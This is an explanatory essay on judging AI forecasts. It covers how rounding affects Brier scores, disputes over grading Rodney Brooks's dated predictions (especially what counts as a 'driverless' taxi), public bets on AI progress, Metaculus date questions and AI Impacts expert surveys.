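Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people gave probabilities on 380 yes-or-no questions. Some of these were date limits in all but name, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The researchers calculated Brier scores, on which someone who gives an event a 60% chance gets 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the scale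 from 0% to 100% into seven, three or two equal classes, rounded every forecast to the middle of its class and scored it again. On average, the scores got worse by these amounts:

| Forecasters | Seven classes | Three classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters, the top 2% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

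The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their errors were very low to begin with, so even a small increase is a large percentage. A few questions also pull the average up, and the median loss with two classes was 142%. Still, better forecasters lost more accuracy when the researchers rounded their numbers.

A date bracket tells readers only whether the forecaster thinks the event will happen in time, so the closest match is rounding probabilities into two classes. This rounding turns every claim that is more likely than not into a 75% claim. If a forecaster is 95% sure of a "no earlier than" claim and that probability is right, his expected Brier score is 0.0475. A reader who takes the claim as 75% likely can expect a score of 0.0875, which is 84% worse.

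The result may not carry over fully to Brooks's kind of list. People made the forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show how much precision is worth over several years. The difference between 60% and 65% may well mean less for an event in 2045 than for one next month. The researchers also rounded the numbers themselves, so they did not test what happens when forecasters choose vague words from the start.

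Their results for very confident forecasts are more relevant to NETs, which forecasters presumably publish when they are fairly sure. When they rounded forecasts below about 15% or above about 85% to the midpoint of the lowest or highest of the seven classes, the whole group's median score improved by 0.5%. On a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it improved by 7.5%. The superforecasters' median Brier score on such forecasts got 32% worse. Most people who are very sure of a limit therefore probably lose little by saying "about 90%" instead of choosing between 91% and 97%, but the best forecasters would do better to give the exact figure.

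## How vague terms are settled

To score a date limit, a grader needs to know when the event happened, but people disagree about whether some of the events Brooks lists have happened yet.

Brooks anticipated arguments over definitions because he had one shortly before he published the list. He had tweeted that people got to the Moon and back without AI or machine learning. Someone objected that engineers had tracked the spacecraft with Kalman filtering, a way of estimating a position from imperfect measurements, and that this was machine learning. Brooks disagreed, writing that machine learning uses examples to build something a program can apply to new inputs later, while a Kalman filter saves nothing for the next problem. He saw from the exchange how far people will stretch a word to protect what they already believe, and he resolved to be specific. He defined "flying car" at length, but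 in 2018 he never said what he meant by "driverless".

His list contains at least four kinds of vagueness:

| What is unclear | Example | Why graders can disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A word whose meaning shifts | "Driverless" taxis (NET 2032 for one city); a "flying car" (NET 2036) | People start using the word for something else |
| An unmarked threshold | Dexterous robot hands "generally available" (NET 2030, BY 2040) | The row gives no price, sales figure or level of skill |
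| A state nobody can observe | Investors "figure out" that they need more than deep learning (NET 2021) | The change happens in people's heads |
| A verdict of opinion | The "generally agreed upon" next big thing in AI (NET 2023, BY 2027) | The row doesn't say whose agreement counts |

### Flying cars, robot hands and investors' minds

A written definition keeps a prediction testable when a word changes its meaning. Brooks defined a flying car as one that could go anywhere an ordinary car can. Someone in office clothes, with no pilot's licence and a few hours of special training, had to be able to travel about 100 miles in it, much of the way by air, without filing a plan. The term was later applied to electric helicopters, but this doesn't change how his prediction is judged. Brooks describes a journalist who trained for seven days and bought a flight suit to fly a single-seat aircraft over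 private farmland or water. The aircraft doesn't meet his definition because of the week of training, the flight suit and its inability to travel by road.

The definition only helps people who have read it. In January 2026 a reader of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote that the flying-car prediction was about to fail because a company called Alef had started manufacturing. Other readers replied that no video shows Alef's vehicle changing from car to aircraft, and that it will be limited to about 25 mph on public roads. A vehicle that slow can't use a freeway, so it doesn't go everywhere a car goes. The prediction's row in the table contains only the claim that any US resident with enough money can buy a flying car. The definition is in the text above the table in the 2018 post.

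The row on robot hands has no definition. One grader might accept an expensive hand that sorts parcels and date its arrival to 2029. Another might require a hand that can button a shirt and date its arrival to 2045. The first date is too early for NET 2030, and the second is too late for BY 2040. A forecaster who sets the standard afterwards can choose one that puts the event inside his window.

In January 2026 Brooks noted that suction grippers had become much better than jointed hands at picking objects out of jumbled piles. He added that the laboratory demonstrations he had mentioned in 2018 were of jointed hands. His old comment had covered "robotic hands or end effectors", and an end effector is any device at the tip of a robot arm, including a suction cup. Excluding suction cups is reasonable because the row says "hands", but he should have stated the exclusion in 2018.

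In the row on investors, his first failure, Brooks never said what would show when they had changed their minds. He did better with a similar row on when the press and researchers would outgrow the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation). In January 2023 he pointed out that press coverage of ChatGPT had not mentioned the test, which anyone can check in a newspaper archive. A forecaster can usually predict something people would do after changing their minds, instead of predicting the change itself.

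### The next big thing

In January 2024 Brooks called ChatGPT and its relatives the "indisputable next big thing" and counted them as fulfilling his prediction. A year earlier he had thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He had also predicted that researchers had already published papers about whatever the next big thing turned out to be, and *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind ChatGPT and similar models, had come out in June 2017.

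The Los Angeles Times accepted Brooks's verdict within days, but in a column about his scorecard, so this is hardly independent evidence. A reader on Hacker News (2025) called the prediction "clearly false", arguing that a large language model is deep learning on a larger scale. Brooks doesn't dispute the technical point, and explained in January 2026 that language models are built on the same kind of networks with many more layers. If "beyond deep learning" means a different technique, none has arrived yet, so NET 2023 is still right and BY 2027 remains open until the end of 2027.

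Brooks's best evidence is a reply he left in the comments under his 2018 post. A reader called Yann had objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks answered that he meant only that the hype would move to a new "poster child", and that applicants to the top graduate schools would mention it more often than deep learning. He wrote this years before ChatGPT, so he did not choose the test to fit the outcome. Language models very probably pass it, and a university could check using its old applications.

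Even so, Brooks had to choose the date. He says language models were in the public mind in December 2022 but only became the big thing during 2023. Had he dated the agreement to that December, NET 2023 would have failed by a few weeks. He admits he was "lucky on that date". He also stated the upper limit more firmly in a later summary, quoted in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024), where he said the next big thing would come "certainly by 2027". He expressed no such certainty in the 2018 table.

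### What "driverless" meant

Two of the taxi rows have caused most of the argument. One gives NET 2032 for a driverless taxi service that covers at least part of a major US city and offers "arbitrary pick and drop off locations". Brooks commented that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this. The other gives NET 2028 for "such 'taxi' service as above" in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities.

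When Brooks wrote these predictions, a "driverless" car usually had somebody at the wheel in case it made a mistake. He recalled a tweet joking that customers could recognise a driverless Uber by the two people in the front seats instead of one. Waymo had begun running cars in Phoenix with nobody inside only a few weeks earlier. The obvious question was whether the driver's seat was empty, and Brooks didn't say whether a car still counted as driverless if somebody could help it remotely.

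Brooks filled this gap a year later, in a note dated 1 January 2019 that he reprinted in his 2023 scorecard. He wrote that truly driverless means no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". By his account, every taxi service of this kind still had safety drivers on board then.

In May 2022 he took three rides in one evening with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in San Francisco, and described the service as "truly driverless". In November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Vogt said that cars often asked for help before they were sure they needed it, and that many solved the problem before a person looked. He also thought the staffing figure included people who cleaned and charged the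 cars.

Two months later, Brooks wrote in capitals that this was not driverless. He was embarrassed that Cruise had fooled him, and said people should assume the same about Waymo until it clearly stated otherwise. He applied the same test as in 2019, but now had a fact that no passenger could have seen. On his reading, settling a prediction about taxis on public streets depends on information that only the companies have.

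His reason for caring about this is economic. Driverless taxis were meant to eliminate the cost of a driver, but remote staff cost money too, which makes it harder for a company to earn a profit and so slows its spread to other cities.

### What the remote staff do

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, ranks automation from level 0 to level 5. Brooks explains that nobody needs to take over the driving at levels 4 and 5. A level 4 car may be restricted to certain areas or weather, while a level 5 car has no such restrictions. In 2018, according to Brooks, "self-driving" implicitly meant level 4. He says today's robotaxis look like level 4 from outside but fall somewhat short because they call people when stuck.

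Waymo described part of this work in December 2025, after a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars blocking junctions. According to the statement, which Brooks quotes, the cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may "occasionally request a confirmation check". They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo said it introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now changing the software so that cars could act more decisively.

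Brooks describes a larger human effort by three groups: agents whom passengers can call, staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic signal or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who go out to shut a door that a customer left open. Only the staff who instruct the cars have anything to do with driving. Brooks writes that their advice overrides some of the car's own decisions, but that they don't control the steering wheel, brakes or accelerator.

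This makes his appeal to level 4 weaker than it looks. If the standard is that nobody has to take over, someone who confirms that a car may cross a junction has arguably not taken over. Even his 2019 wording, "operating it remotely", fits someone steering from an office better than someone answering a question. But a car that waits at a broken traffic light until somebody answers can't finish the trip by itself, and the companies had led people to expect that it could.

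Figures for how often people help driverless cars differ widely. Brooks (2025) cites reports of one intervention every one to two miles for the services then running. A Hacker News reader countered with California's records for 2024, which by his account show about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" for Waymo and 28,000 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Another reader, who said he had worked on such systems, explained that a disengagement is a full return to manual control, so remote advice doesn't count. The first reader said he hadn't known this, and agreed that a car needing help every 10 or 20 minutes would not be level 4. Neither had a figure for how often Waymo's cars receive remote advice, which they needed to settle the question.

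### Hemming and hawing

By January 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers around San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, and had given about four million rides in 2024. Brooks had predicted that such a service would come no earlier than 2032, and he conceded that Waymo's "looks and feels like" it, eight years early. He objected that there were humans in the loop. He also complained that Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where it stopped, and sometimes let him out half a block from his house in the rain.

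*Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) introduced the grade "hemming and hawing" for such cases. Brooks uses it mostly when a company appears to have removed people from a job but they still do part of it out of sight.

Using this grade is candid in one way, because it draws attention to a row that a less honest forecaster would have marked as correct so far. But the grade can only help a NET ("no earlier than") prediction, because it applies when something like the event has come early, which is when a NET is at risk of being marked red. In July 2026 Brooks said that when things haven't happened the way everyone was saying they would, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions."

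Brooks also seems to have closed the one-city taxi row. In his July 2026 summary, he counts six dated predictions left in the table on cars, besides the three NIMLs, but seven remain if the taxi row is still open. Including that row, he has closed 24 of his 36 NETs. Of these, 22 held and one, about investors, failed. His hit rate is 22 out of 23, or 96%, if a grader leaves out the taxi row, and 22 out of 24, or 92%, if it counts as a miss. The choice hardly changes his overall record, but in this row Brooks took his clearest risk on a technology that then made fast progress.

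### One reading for both rows

In July 2026, 18 months early, Brooks marked his NET 2028 prediction in the 50-city row as correct. He wrote that he had originally meant "really driverless", but that the world had changed and he would now count Waymo's kind of service. He still excluded cars with a safety driver in either front seat, as in Tesla's service. Waymo had served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. To prove the prediction wrong, it would have to go from ten to fifty in 2027, and Brooks had not heard that it would try.

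Three readings of "driverless" give these verdicts:

| Reading | One city, NET 2032 | 50 cities, NET 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: nobody helps with the driving, even from a distance | Still open | Almost certainly right |
| Literal: no driver, and every other word of the row also applies | Wrong, unless "arbitrary" means the exact address | Almost certainly right |
| Popular: an empty driver's seat and an app | Wrong by about eight years | Almost certainly right |

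The 50-city row has the same result under all three readings, so Brooks's generosity did not hurt his score there. The reading matters only for the one-city row, where he was not as generous. If Waymo's service counts for 50 cities, it also counts for San Francisco, and NET 2032 was wrong by about eight years, which carries a quantile penalty of 7.2 at 90% confidence. If remote help disqualifies the service, both limits have held so far and Brooks doesn't need a special grade for either.

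A more charitable reading is that Brooks was arguing that if even Waymo's kind of service won't reach 50 cities before 2028, a stricter kind certainly won't. He could have argued this without changing the meaning of anything, and his remark that he had made the row "easier to pass" suggests that it was partly what he had in mind. But he also wrote that he would allow the "watered down system" to qualify where he had predicted truly driverless taxis, because the world had changed, and that reason applies equally to the one-city row.

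Under the popular reading, an older prediction might also be wrong. Brooks had predicted that the first driverless service in a major city would come no earlier than 2022, and Waymo started a taxi service with no drivers in Chandler, near Phoenix, during 2019. A grader who counts Chandler as part of a major city and accepts such a limited service could mark the prediction wrong. Brooks judged in January 2022 that nothing meaningful had happened, "even in Chandler".

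Reading the predictions literally produces some odd results. Brooks expected the first taxis to use marked stops reserved for them, but Waymo's cars choose where to pull over. On a literal reading, a company that skips reserved stops has not provided the service in the first row, although passengers would probably prefer what it offers. "As above" in the 50-city row refers to a row in which the cars are also used with human drivers at other times. In January 2025 Brooks thought this double use was unlikely before 2050, so Waymo could serve all 100 of the biggest cities without breaking the limit as literally worded.

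### Could any service fail the test?

The Hacker News reader who disputed the next big thing also made the sharpest criticism, calling Brooks's bar "so broad and ambiguous" that probably nothing Waymo did would clear it. If Waymo announced that people intervened only once every 1,000 miles, Brooks could reply that this would mean 3.26 billion interventions a year over the 3.26 trillion miles Americans drove in 2024. The reader suspected that even if Waymo cut its cars off from the internet, Brooks would complain about where they stopped.

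He was right that Brooks had set no limit on how much help is too much. Another reader suggested that if people had to step in every mile or two, the cars would not really be driving themselves, but they would be if it was every 20 or 100 miles and the cars requested the help. In one of his newer predictions, Brooks calls the rate of human intervention the key measure of whether self-driving cars succeed, because it determines profits, but he doesn't say what rate would be low enough.

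A year later a different reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and gave a second example. Brooks had predicted that no lab would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home before 2026. In January 2026 he refused to count small four-legged robots, partly because they were unsafe near children and could do nothing useful besides scramble. The row lists steps, clutter and narrow pathways, but not children or usefulness. Someone defended him by replying that the robots don't navigate *around* clutter but charge through it, and asked whether a 1990s toy car with its trigger taped down would also count. This argument is better than Brooks's because it relies on the row's wording.

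His case on "driverless" is stronger than his critics allow. He published the rule against remote operation in January 2019, more than four years before Cruise and Waymo opened their paid round-the-clock services in San Francisco, so he did not invent it to avoid counting Waymo's cars as driverless. The standard can also be met in principle. He says the warehouse robots that his company, Robust.AI, sells have no remote operators, although workers nearby can grab one and redirect it.

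The industry also changed what it was offering. A Hacker News reader recalled that companies had promised cars that people could send across town to collect a child from school. Passengers got a taxi that works in parts of a few cities. Brooks was answering the original promises, and a sceptic shouldn't have to accept a new definition that a company adopts to match what it can deliver. He expects the same to happen to "humanoid robots", which he thinks will soon have wheels for feet and one to three arms but keep the name.

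His best defence may not depend on remote staff. In 2018 he wrote above the table that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the true test would come when the owners of driverless taxis were making money. Cruise was losing $5 million a day at the start of 2023. Waymo's revenue was about $350 million a year by the end of 2025, but a reader in the 2025 discussion said that, to his knowledge, it had published no official figures showing whether its rides made a profit.

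If profit is the test, the one-city limit has not been broken, as far as anyone outside the company can tell. This reading also answers the complaint that Brooks would never accept any service as proof that his prediction was wrong. A company could keep its remote staff and still prove him wrong by publishing accounts that show a profit in 2029. But this reading gives up the strict rule, because remote help would then matter only for what it costs. A critic could also point out that the word "profitable" appears in just one row of the table, about a garage where cars park themselves, and that the word would be unnecessary there if profit were the test for every row.

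### Ways to settle a disputed row

*Grading by the letter* means using only the words of the row. Anyone can do this, even after the forecaster's death, and the forecaster can't claim he meant something else. It works well for a number, such as 30% of car sales. Brooks gets one correct verdict on the taxis because Waymo's cars don't double as ordinary cabs, but readers learn nothing about his judgement from that. The method also can't settle what "driverless" means, because the 2018 post doesn't define it.

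*Grading by intent* means asking what the forecaster was trying to predict. This avoids absurd results and gives a sensible answer about "the next big thing". But the forecaster is the main source of evidence about his intent, and on his own blog he is also the grader. One safeguard is to accept only what he wrote before the event. For Brooks this would include the definition of a flying car, the remark about viable businesses, the reply to Yann and the note from January 2019, but not what he said in 2026 about suction cups or children's safety. Another safeguard is to let somebody else decide, as people often do when they bet.

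*A grader can report a verdict under each reading.* For the one-city row, the verdict could be "open if remote help disqualifies a service, wrong since 2024 if it doesn't". Readers who care about riding in a taxi with an empty front seat would learn that Brooks was far too pessimistic, and those who care about getting rid of the labour would learn that he may yet be right. One commenter on Hacker News argued that people learn little from a simple yes or no and more from how a forecaster has to adjust his views. This method preserves that information, but the forecaster no longer has a single hit rate. The grader also has to apply each reading to every row it affects, or the forecaster can choose a strict reading for some rows and a loose one for others.

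*Voiding the question* means that the grader removes the row and counts it neither for nor against. This is right for the investors' row, because no evidence could have settled it. But routinely voiding disputed rows favours the sceptic. Nobody argues about a NET when nothing resembling the event has happened, so the disputed rows are mostly those where something came close. Suppose a sceptic publishes 20 NETs, of which 16 pass quietly and four end in arguments over something that looks like the event. If two of those four really failed, the true hit rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Voiding all four raises it to 16 out of 16, or 100%. With BYs, routine voiding favours the promoter, who can point to a weak product just before the deadline and ask for the question to be dropped.

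"Hemming and hawing" has much the same effect as voiding, except that the row stays visible. A reader in the Hacker News discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) suggested putting the scorecard on a third-party forecasting platform so that Brooks would not make the decision. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but an outsider would still have to decide what "driverless" meant in 2018.

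For Brooks's taxis, the fairest solution is to report the verdicts side by side, with his 2019 note as the main reading because he published it before the dispute. On that reading, he closed the one-city row too soon, because the limit is still more than five years away. If Waymo stops using remote help in 2030, NET 2032 will be wrong even by his own strict test, so he should reopen the row.

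## How bets, platforms and surveys put dates on AI

Brooks chooses his own questions, grades them himself and risks only his reputation. People who disagree about AI also put dates on their claims through bets, forecasting platforms and surveys of experts, which differ from his list in these ways:

| Format | What people state | Who decides | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date bracket | A limit, without a probability | Usually the forecaster | Reputation |
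| Bet | A deadline and two stakes | A rule or judge the bettors agreed on | Money |
| Platform | A probability for every range of dates | The platform or the question's author | Points and rank |
| Expert survey | A year or a probability, usually published only as a group result | Often nobody | Usually nothing |

### How stakes imply a probability

In August 2026 five people bet on whether the US economy will soon grow explosively because of AI. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if real GDP per person rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't decide the bet. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's $240,000.

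Let b be the stake of the side that expects the event by the deadline, s the stake of the sceptics, and p the chance of the event. The believers win s with probability p and lose b with probability 1 − p. On average they make money if ps is greater than (1 − p)b, which means

p > b / (b + s)

and the sceptics make money if p is lower. For the growth bet the break-even point is 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%. Moll and Ho are therefore saying "no earlier than 2034" with at least 80% confidence. MacAskill's side is claiming only that the chance is above 20%, so someone who thinks explosive growth unlikely could still sensibly join it.

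Most bettors leave readers to calculate the probability implied by the stakes. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), gives it as 16.67%, alongside the stakes of $5,000 and $25,000.

A single bet shows only whether each person's probability is above or below the break-even point, but offering bets with two deadlines can show more. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and a co-author listed several AI milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a deadline. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or three to one in their own favour for 1 January 2030. Anyone willing to accept both offers would be putting the chance of at least two milestones happening above 50% by the first date and above 75% by the second. These are two points on the same curve that a forecaster describes with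 quantiles.

### Caplan's midterms

Barnett took the optimistic side in his next bet, against Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. Caplan believes that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. Under the terms in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029, and the AI may take each exam once. If it gets an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500; otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500.

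With equal stakes, the break-even point is a 50% chance of winning. Caplan presumably thought Barnett's chance was far lower, but the bet doesn't show this. Getting As on five out of six exams is harder than it sounds. If an AI has an 80% chance of an A on each exam, independently, Barnett wins only about 66% of the time. At 90% per exam, he wins about 89% of the time.

Barnett paid his $500 in January 2023, six years before the deadline, which makes the odds slightly worse for him. The terms already compensate him for expected inflation, but if he could have earned 2% a year on top of that, he is giving up about $563 for the chance of getting $1,000, and his break-even probability rises to about 56%.

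Caplan grades the exams, so like Brooks he is judging his own case. But Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an exam with the next most recent one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back. Caplan accepted a similar role in a later bet about AI and economic growth, and says in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he is humbled by the trust. Under the midterm bet, if either man dies or is incapacitated and can't comply, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

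The bet began to look bad for Caplan within three months. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports that GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan suspected that the model had seen his blog post in training, though knowledgeable friends told him it hadn't. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) describes a better test, in which the model took that autumn's new midterm and scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A.

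Neither result settles the bet, which depends on Caplan's six latest midterms at the time of the test. A bracket would have ended as soon as any AI earned five As out of six. Caplan will probably lose, since Barnett can use any system available by January 2029 and a model from 2023 was already getting As.

### Five prompts for an image model

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 AI would master image compositionality, the ability to put the parts of a description together correctly. Alexander (2025) writes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that DALL-E 2, the best-known image model when they made the bet, couldn't draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. The reader, Vitor, thought that truly solving the problem would be "AI-complete", about as hard as building a human-level AI.

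They reduced this disagreement to five prompts. One was for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. According to Surge AI, a company that organises human ratings of AI output, a model had to produce at least one accurate image in ten tries for three of the five prompts.

Alexander declared victory after three months in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. He withdrew the claim after an independent evaluation found the pictures insufficient. Surge's raters later tested two newer models, and Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that both had failed. DALL·E 3 got a cat in a top hat right nine times out of ten, but most of the basketballs in another prompt were more orange than red. Chen still expected Alexander to win by 2025.

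About six months before the deadline, another reader tested a newer Google model in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* and judged that it had passed four of the five prompts, failing only on the raven. ChatGPT's 4o model settled the bet in June 2025 when it passed, and Alexander claimed the win again.

An enthusiast can win a "by" prediction on any day before the deadline, so he has a reason to claim victory early and repeatedly. Brooks closes his "no earlier than" rows early because he thinks success has become impossible. In both cases, someone else should check the claim. Alexander had such a check, so his first claim caused him only some embarrassment.

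The outside judge also gave forecasters something definite to predict. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would pass to Chen's satisfaction in 2023. The community gave this a 90% chance, but the answer was no. This gives a Brier score of 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible. The 85 forecasters were right about what image models would soon do, but they expected it about eighteen months too early.

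Even a clear win may not settle the original argument. Marcus (2025), in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, grants that Alexander has a strong case on the specifics of the bet but denies that AI has solved compositionality. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a model that draws a prompt correctly only 20% of the time still has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The bet shows that a model *can* combine the elements of a prompt, but not that it does so reliably. If Vitor meant to test reliability, he could have asked for eight good images out of ten.

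### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus made a larger bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film, learning almost any new video game within hours and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

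The break-even point is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Brundage should accept only if he is more confident than that. Marcus should accept if he thinks Brundage's chance of winning is below 91%, so he could take the bet even if he expected to lose. After they published the terms, they added a note that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

Both men have also pledged to donate their full stakes whoever wins. The loser gives up only the choice of charity, so the 91% holds only to the extent that each man cares which charity gets the money. Brundage, for example, would lose little if he approved of the charity Marcus chose.

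The list is harder than "eight out of ten" suggests. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must achieve at least one of these three. One reader commented that any of them would go well beyond what he expected of general AI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

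Judges whom both men accept will decide, and they may take months and consult anyone they like. They must consider what is technically feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work on a task, so a task can count even if nobody has built a system for it by the deadline. This is fair to Brundage, since companies may have no commercial reason to try some of the tasks, but the judges must then estimate what AI could do as well as check what it has done.

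The bet remains open. In *25 Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025), Marcus was highly confident that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. He later counted this prediction as correct and thought that perhaps none of the tasks had been solved. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, agreed but thought AI might have passed the reading task. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. All these judgements predate the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about how the bet stands now.

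### A date question on Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people compete for points. On a date question, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site combines the answers. Its best-known question of this kind asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed this distribution from 1,674 forecasters:

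| Date | Chance that the announcement comes earlier |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | 25% |
| 19 April 2027 | 50% |
| 5 June 2030 | 75% |
| End of the range, in 2200 | 97.7% |

The remaining 2.3% is for anything later than the range, including never. Readers can derive any bracket from the distribution. For example, "not before 9 January 2026" and "by 5 June 2030" each had a 75% probability.

An earlier version of the Metaculus question *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires a single system to pass four tests: a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a Winograd test, the mathematics section of the SAT college entrance exam and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system's developers can demonstrate this or credibly state that it could pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.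 The arrival date is the day somebody first publicly describes the system, even if the vote comes later.

It is easy to overlook that a single system must pass all four tests. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that three of the four had been met and only the Atari game was left. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Even if all three results are valid, they don't show that any one of these systems could pass all three tests.

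Metaculus can annul a question if one of its assumptions turns out to be false, and then nobody gains or loses points. This question could be annulled because the last Loebner Prize contest was in 2019. But the wording asks only for a test *of the type* used there, so the judges may still be able to resolve it. Annulment protects forecasters from a badly written question, though it carries the same risk of bias as voiding a row in Brooks's list.

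Forecasters can also change their answers whenever they like, so anyone grading the crowd has to choose a day. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* used the forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid giving credit for answers that had become obvious. The choice would matter here, because the median has moved considerably:

| Forecast as of | Median | Time until the median |
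|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | About 22 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | About 20 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | About 25 months |

The last row comes from Metaculus's own list of questions, when about 1,800 people had made forecasts. Its later date is no evidence that the forecasters had become more sceptical, because a median also moves later as time passes without the event. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a 25% chance by 1 September 2025, 50% by 14 October 2026 and 75% by 8 May 2029. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 45% of it would have gone by 26 July 2026. Had nobody changed their mind and the site only deleted the dates that went by, the median of what remained would have been in February 2029. The actual median was about five months earlier.

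### Two ways to ask for the same date

AI Impacts, a research project, has asked the largest groups of experts about dates for AI. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The questions were nearly identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022.

The surveys ask about the same event in two ways. Some respondents, chosen at random, give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The others give the chance that it will happen within ten years, twenty years and a longer period. If people's beliefs were consistent, it wouldn't matter which question they got. Someone who puts the 50% point 40 years away must also think there is a 50% chance within 40 years.

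In the 2016 survey, respondents' answers implied later dates when they were asked for a probability than when they were asked for a year. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of this within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. That median should have been about 50%, because half of the first group put the 50% point at 40 years or sooner. AI Impacts found the same pattern for most of the narrower tasks and occupations it asked about.

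Nobody has established why, but the wording of the questions may explain it. "In which year is it 50% likely?" assumes that the chance will reach 50% at some point, so the respondent only has to pick a plausible date. With "How likely is it by 2056?", respondents can easily think of things that could still go wrong by then, and a low number sounds cautious. The first question is close to an enthusiast's forecast and the second to a sceptic's "no earlier than", so the two camps may differ partly because they choose to answer different questions.

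AI Impacts deals with this by combining the two groups. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves and reads off the year in which the average reaches 50%. The published date therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as what the researchers believe. The choices involved are complicated, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) discusses them.

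A change in the event itself has a much larger effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports these dates from the 2023 survey:

| What machines could do better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents' date for all occupations is 69 years later than their date for all tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. It also points out that publishing papers on AI and forecasting its progress are different skills.

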